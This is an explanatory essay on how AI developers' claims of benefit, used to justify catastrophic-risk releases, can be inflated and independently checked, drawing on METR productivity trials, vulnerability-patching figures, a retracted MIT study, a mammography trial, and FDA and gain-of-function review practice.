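### Weighing benefits in public

The best argument for Anthropic's new approach is that companies weigh benefits anyway. A developer that calls a risk "acceptable" has decided that some benefit justifies it, since nobody would accept even a small chance of mass death for nothing. Version 2.2 contained a judgment of this kind, but readers could not see the reasoning. With a published determination, they can see that it gives no figures, counts the company's own position as a benefit, and sets aside the effect on the race. Employees, at least 200 of whom receive the full report, can also hold the company to what it wrote.

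It is also more honest about competition. A company that promises to stop at a fixed limit, then breaks that promise when a rival passes it, has misled everyone who relied on the promise. Anthropic now warns that it may continue even if the absolute risk is high, so governments know they cannot count on voluntary restraint.

One objection is that Anthropic is judging the value of its own existence. thezvi, who sees both sides of the argument, writes that "Obviously they cannot be objective about this". The people who approve the determination have built their careers on the belief that the world is better with Anthropic at the frontier, and many of them would lose a great deal of money if they concluded otherwise. Even if they are sincere, they could be wrong about the value of their own work, as people often are.

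In February, Anthropic wrote that its account of the benefits might become "more load-bearing" if risks rose. It would then rely more on the argument that is hardest to check as the danger increased. A fixed limit would instead make the developer stop once the risk reached a set level.

But a developer can be candid without giving up a limit on risk. Anthropic could publish its estimates of risk and benefit and still promise not to exceed a stated absolute risk unless a regulator or another independent body agreed. In its policy, Anthropic accepts that it would probably be best for third parties to decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. In its proposals for federal legislation, it also supports testing for catastrophic risks and licensing the evaluators, and it opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes rules at least as strong as the strictest ones Anthropic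 recommends. Until such an independent body exists, Anthropic will keep judging both the risk and the benefits that are supposed to justify it.

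## How benefit claims are inflated and checked

A company that profits from releasing a model is likely to overestimate the model's benefits. Most overestimates come from a few mistakes that honest people also make, so outsiders can check for these mistakes without accusing anyone of lying.

### What a single release adds

Suppose a cure provides 100 units of benefit a year, and an AI release brings it forward by six months. The release adds only 50 units, because the world would have had the cure after those six months anyway, even though it may help people for decades. A developer who credits the release with twenty years of the cure claims 2,000 units, forty times the actual benefit.

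This makes releasing the medical model in the opening case much harder to justify. Its drugs would offset the 8.2 million expected deaths if they prevented one death in a hundred for a little over thirteen years. But only years in which the world would otherwise have lacked the drugs count. If other models or ordinary research would have produced them six months later, the release saves only about 310,000 lives. To offset the expected deaths with a six-month lead, the drugs would have to prevent more than a quarter of all deaths during that time.

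A developer might reply that discoveries build on one another, so the release brings all later medicine forward too. A six-month advance is worth half a year of whatever medicine eventually achieves beyond today's level. If medicine will one day prevent half of today's deaths, that advance would save about 15 million lives, which is more than enough. The developer would then have to show that one model speeds up all of medicine and that the lead never shrinks. If a hundred releases together bring medicine forward by ten years, the average release accounts for about five weeks, or three million lives.

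A pause to improve safeguards gives up only the benefits that would have come during the pause. Delaying the cure by three months loses 25 units of benefit, or less if researchers can keep working with an older model.

Developers can also inflate benefits by counting possible results as if they had already been achieved. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never win approval, so a candidate that would be worth 50 units if it worked has an expected value of about 5. If there is an even chance that researchers using a rival's model would have found the drug just as soon, the expected benefit added by the developer's model falls to about 2.5. Developers have a reason to skip these corrections, since each one lowers the benefit they can claim. Anthropic's February determination was unusual in trying to count only what the company adds.

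### The optimizer's curse

Estimates can mislead even when each one is made honestly and is correct on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, because that option is often one whose value they have overestimated.

The Effective Altruism Forum's page *Optimizer's curse* quotes a simple example in which three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average. With ten options it would be about 1.5, and with a hundred about 2.5, so the more possible products a company compares, the more suspicious it should be of the highest estimate.

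The usual correction is to move each estimate towards the average for options of that kind, and to move it further if the estimate is unreliable. Let *m* be that average, *s* the standard deviation of the options' true values and *e* the standard deviation of the errors. An estimate *x* then becomes

*m* + (*x* − *m*) × *s*²/(*s*² + *e*²)

Suppose models like the medical one prevent 10 days' worth of the world's deaths on average, with *s* equal to 10 days and *e* to 20. The correction then reduces an estimate of 60 days to 10 + 50 × 100/500, or 20 days. The model's expected harm is 48 days' worth of deaths, so it passes the break-even test before the correction and fails badly afterwards. Nobody has the record of past models needed to calculate these inputs, but a developer who skips the correction treats its estimate as exact.

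Competition between developers has a similar effect. Suppose ten companies could each release the same kind of model, which would do slightly more harm than good, and each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly judging it beneficial. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The most optimistic company, which is also the most likely to be wrong, makes the decision for everyone. Bostrom and two co-authors have called this the unilateralist's curse.

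### Being faster and feeling faster

People can misjudge even benefits they experience themselves. In early 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on large open-source projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports that the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but that it made the tasks take 19% longer. Afterwards they still believed AI had saved them time.

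The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* reanalysed the data, allowing for the differences usually found between repeated trials in medicine and economics. It put the probability of an average slowdown at 66% to 79% and found that the data were also compatible with large speed-ups. The trial is therefore better evidence that people misjudge AI's effect on their work than that AI slowed programmers in general.

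METR (2026) reported in February on a later experiment in which 57 developers worked on more than 800 tasks. Those who had taken part in the first trial were 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. New recruits were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. But some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up is probably larger, and calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how large. Benefit estimates can evidently be too low as well, and citing the 2025 slowdown as a fact about current models understates the benefit.

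Surveys avoid that problem but depend on people's impressions. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents said AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026, and they expected the multiple to reach 2.5 within a year. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the earlier trial.

For a decision about releasing a model, the useful comparison is with the best model people already have. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot of this kind. Participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes an AI model, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, making them 1.8 times as fast. This result measures counterfactual benefit, though only for a single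 task that suits AI well.

METR also spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models at about twice the previous pace on well-defined tasks. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the result. The speed-up is also hard to count as a benefit, because faster AI research brings forward both better medicines and more dangerous models.

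### From output to results

Anthropic's search for flaws in open-source software is a rare case where the public can follow an AI system's output towards a real benefit. The table uses figures from Anthropic's dashboard (2026), updated on November 2. Maintainers are the people who look after a piece of software.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models found | 37,966 |
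| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Candidates that those firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers, including 3,225 sent without an outside check | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Flaws that maintainers patched | 629 |

A developer could truthfully describe the project's success with either the first number or the last, although the first is sixty times larger. Anthropic considers patches a more reliable sign of impact than confirmed flaws, but notes that patches take time to create. They also don't protect anyone until people install them.

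*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a harsher account by the security company VulnCheck, counts only 217 fixed flaws. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, adds that maintainers had received 4,866 more that were not marked as fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains most of the disagreement. VulnCheck used the "fixed" label in Anthropic's ledger, while the figure of 629 includes every patch maintainers released, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. The public figures also omit flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repair in their own products. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, so it has a commercial interest of its own.

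AI's ability to find software flaws has grown much faster than the number of repairs. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the flaws in one academic test at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. Yet between September 8 and November 2, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings, while the number marked as fixed rose by 15. The company says that human checking is the bottleneck. A better model would therefore add little protection until people could check and repair flaws faster.

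Benefit figures also tend to leave out the work that AI creates for others. Of 34 published reports about curl, a widely used program for transferring data, VulnCheck found that the maintainers had rejected 19, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and not yet assessed the other nine. The ledger also lists more than 1,600 duplicates. VulnCheck thinks that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the flaw first, in which case Anthropic's discovery adds nothing.

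The same gap appears in ordinary companies. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 300 million work events at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026, comparing firms that adopted AI tools at different times. AI agents raised lines of code by 30% and code submissions by 23%. The effect on finished work was small and not statistically significant, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12%. Reviewers took longer over the new code and sent more of it back.

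*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, describes similar evidence from a panel of 22,000 developers. Individual gains persisted, but review times and bugs grew several times faster than the gains did. It also notes that Anthropic's internal study, which reported large gains, partly measured the volume of merged code. Test scores can mislead in the same way. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that ranked highest on Epoch's own capability index.

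### Forecasts of economic growth

Economists disagree widely about what AI will do for the economy. In 2023 Goldman Sachs forecast that generative AI could raise world output by 7% over ten years. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, forecast in 2024 that AI would raise American productivity by no more than 0.66% over a similar period. Both forecasts predate the current models and are far below the growth of 10% a year that Jones assumed for illustration.

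At Jones's exchange rate, a permanent 0.6% rise in everyone's consumption would offset a 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction. If consumption everywhere rose in line with Acemoglu's forecast, a decade of AI's economic gains would offset about one release carrying that risk, or about a dozen under the Goldman Sachs forecast. Justifying many such releases by economic growth therefore requires forecasts well above either of these.

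Current data do not settle which forecast is right, but Chen and Stratton's results count against the most optimistic ones in the short run. Programming is one of the tasks AI does best, and even there the firms' finished output rose by at most 12% in total. Their data end in March 2026, before the release of the latest models, and firms may find ways to speed up reviews.

### A result that collapsed and some that held up

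In November 2024 a doctoral student at MIT posted a paper on AI and the discovery of new materials. The student claimed to have studied a company with more than 1,000 researchers and found that teams with an AI tool produced 44% more new materials, 39% more patents and 17% more product innovations. The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be* reports that the findings received broad coverage, including in *Nature* and The Decoder itself.

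Six months later, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Acemoglu and his colleague David Autor, thanked in a footnote to the paper, had raised concerns with the university. They made their view public because they feared the paper was influencing projections of AI's effect on science. Many people had already accepted the paper's precise and welcome numbers, although it had not been peer reviewed.

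A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening shows how much better the evidence can be. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. In standard screening, two radiologists read each scan. In the AI group, an AI system sorted scans by whether they needed one reader or two and helped the radiologists detect cancers. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and gave no more false alarms.

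The trial's main purpose was to check that screening with AI did not miss more cancers. Cancers appeared between screenings in 1.55 women per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without, a difference of 12%. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer such cancers to 18% more, which met the trial's standard that AI be at most 20% worse. This does not establish that AI reduced these cancers, and Diagnostic Imaging (2026) quotes the lead author as saying that the study "was not powered to show superiority". Yet ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* overstates the result, saying that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in later years.

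The improvement in detection is real, but it does not justify releasing a dangerous general-purpose model, because hospitals can have a program that reads X-rays whether or not the general-purpose model is released. The X-ray program also cannot help anyone make a pathogen. Many of the medical benefits that people credit to AI may come from specialized systems like this one.

Some benefits do come from the most capable general models. Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks, in a collaboration with its maker, Mozilla. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of all the high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in 2025. This is stronger evidence than an AI developer's own count, because Mozilla is responsible for the software and judged how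 serious the flaws were.

Mathematical proofs are easier still to verify. AI systems have proved results that mathematicians had sought for decades, and a computer can check a formal proof line by line, so nobody has to trust the company that produced it. But a theorem's practical value is much harder to establish than its truth. Under like-for-like netting, a theorem would count against a catastrophic risk only if it helped to save lives.

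### How other fields check benefits

Drug companies also profit from products that can kill people, and in the United States they need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) explains that a company must provide "substantial evidence" that its drug works, and the benefits must outweigh the risks. The agency decides whether to approve the drug, using evidence that comes mostly from the company.

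FDA reviewers compare a drug with the treatments patients already have, so they credit it only with what it adds. They accept more risk if no other treatment exists and less if safer ones do. They can also limit approval to a group of patients who benefit enough. According to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory staff, reviewers fill in a grid with the evidence, uncertainties and conclusions for each of four topics: the disease, current treatments, the drug's benefits and its risks.

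The FDA tolerates less risk in preventive medicines because the people who take them may be healthy. Nearly everyone exposed to a catastrophic risk from AI is in a similar position, except that they did not choose the exposure. The agency also considers people other than the patients when a drug could spread disease or be misused, which is the part of its work closest to the problem with the medical model.

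Gain-of-function research is a closer parallel. It alters viruses, sometimes making them more dangerous, partly to help scientists prepare for future pandemics, so its benefits and its worst harms are of the same kind. In May 2015, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, unanimously approved principles for assessing the risks and benefits (NSABB, 2015). The National Institutes of Health (NIH) then commissioned an independent assessment from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific and a separate ethical analysis (NSABB, 2016).

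*Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) describes an eight-month study of influenza viruses and coronaviruses. The study estimated the risk of accidents numerically, estimated the risk of deliberate harm partly numerically, and assessed the benefits separately. Its risk estimates covered the danger that altered viruses added compared with research on natural ones. The assessment of benefits drew partly on interviews (Gryphon Scientific, *Interview Guides for Risk and Benefit Analysis of Gain-of-Function Research*, 2016). At a public meeting in January 2016, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) asked whether the study had overstated or understated any risks or benefits (NSABB, *All Session I Presentations*, 2016).

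AI regulators could copy the practice of settling the method before seeing the results and letting outsiders challenge both sides of the comparison. But the NIH was not a neutral client, because it funds research on viruses. The process also relied on interviews, which are less reliable than measured outcomes. The experts interviewed could have misjudged their own work, as METR's programmers did.

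### What a test for AI would require

A developer using benefits to justify a catastrophic risk would first have to describe what would be available without the release, including older models, rivals' models and a restricted version of the same model. It would also have to name in advance the results it expected, such as approved drugs or installed repairs, and estimate them in the same units as the risk.

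Limited releases are a cheap way to measure part of the benefit. Suppose 200 laboratories apply for early access to the medical model, and the developer has room for 100. If the developer chose the 100 by lottery and the others kept using the best older model, comparing the two groups after six months would show what the new model added. Independent evaluators would need access to the raw data, a fee that did not depend on the result, and the right to publish.

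Six months is too short to count cures, so evaluators would have to count early-stage results, such as drug candidates that pass a standard laboratory test. They could multiply the number of candidates by the share of similar ones that have led to approved drugs in the past. AI may produce better or worse candidates than people do, so evaluators would have to update that share as results came in.

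A test like this would miss unforeseen uses, which have mattered a great deal for technologies such as electricity and the internet. This is a good reason not to demand proof of benefit for ordinary software, but a weak reason to accept a real chance of catastrophe, because a model with unforeseen uses may also have unforeseen dangers.

### Whether risk claims deserve the same doubt

Estimates of risk can be inflated in most of the same ways. An opponent of the medical model can blame it for the danger of AI as a whole, or ignore that attackers will soon get the same help elsewhere. People can also treat a dangerous ability as if it were a disaster. VulnCheck traced the discovery of 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. The others could still be harmful, since the point of finding them was to repair them before an attack, but the result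 shows that counting flaws measures harm as poorly as it measures benefit.

Interests can distort risk estimates in either direction. Organizations that campaign on AI safety can raise money more easily when the danger seems great. A developer benefits from a low estimate when it wants to release a model, and sometimes from a high one when it wants the model to seem powerful.

Researchers can test some steps on the way to a catastrophe. For example, in February 2026 METR published Luca Righetti's lessons from helping to run a randomized trial on AI and biology. But nobody can run a trial of the catastrophe itself. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, doctors can be fairly confident that its rate is below 1 in 1,000. Developers can't estimate the risk of catastrophe this way because they have only one world in which to release a model.

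Benefits and risks should therefore be measured against the same baseline, in the same units, and with equally independent checks. But how sure a regulator needs to be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a regulator cannot tell whether the medical model carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction or practically none, and releasing it would save 310,000 lives by bringing drugs forward six months. If the model does carry that risk, the expected death toll is 8.2 million. Release therefore has a positive expected value only if the chance that the model is dangerous is below 310,000 divided by 8.2 million, or 3.8%, so the regulator should be more than 96% sure that it is safe. If the true benefit were half as large, the regulator would have to be 98% sure.

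This higher standard for safety follows from ordinary expected value, so even someone who supports full netting should accept it in such a case. But when a model might itself prevent a catastrophe, wrongly withholding it could do as much harm as wrongly releasing it, and the claim of benefit needs evidence as strong as the claim of safety does.

No one can run a decisive test of superintelligence's benefits or dangers in advance. Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years for human lifespans and the predictions of extinction both rest on argument. Uncertainty about the benefits does not simply offset uncertainty about the dangers, because a decision to wait is much easier to reverse than a launch.
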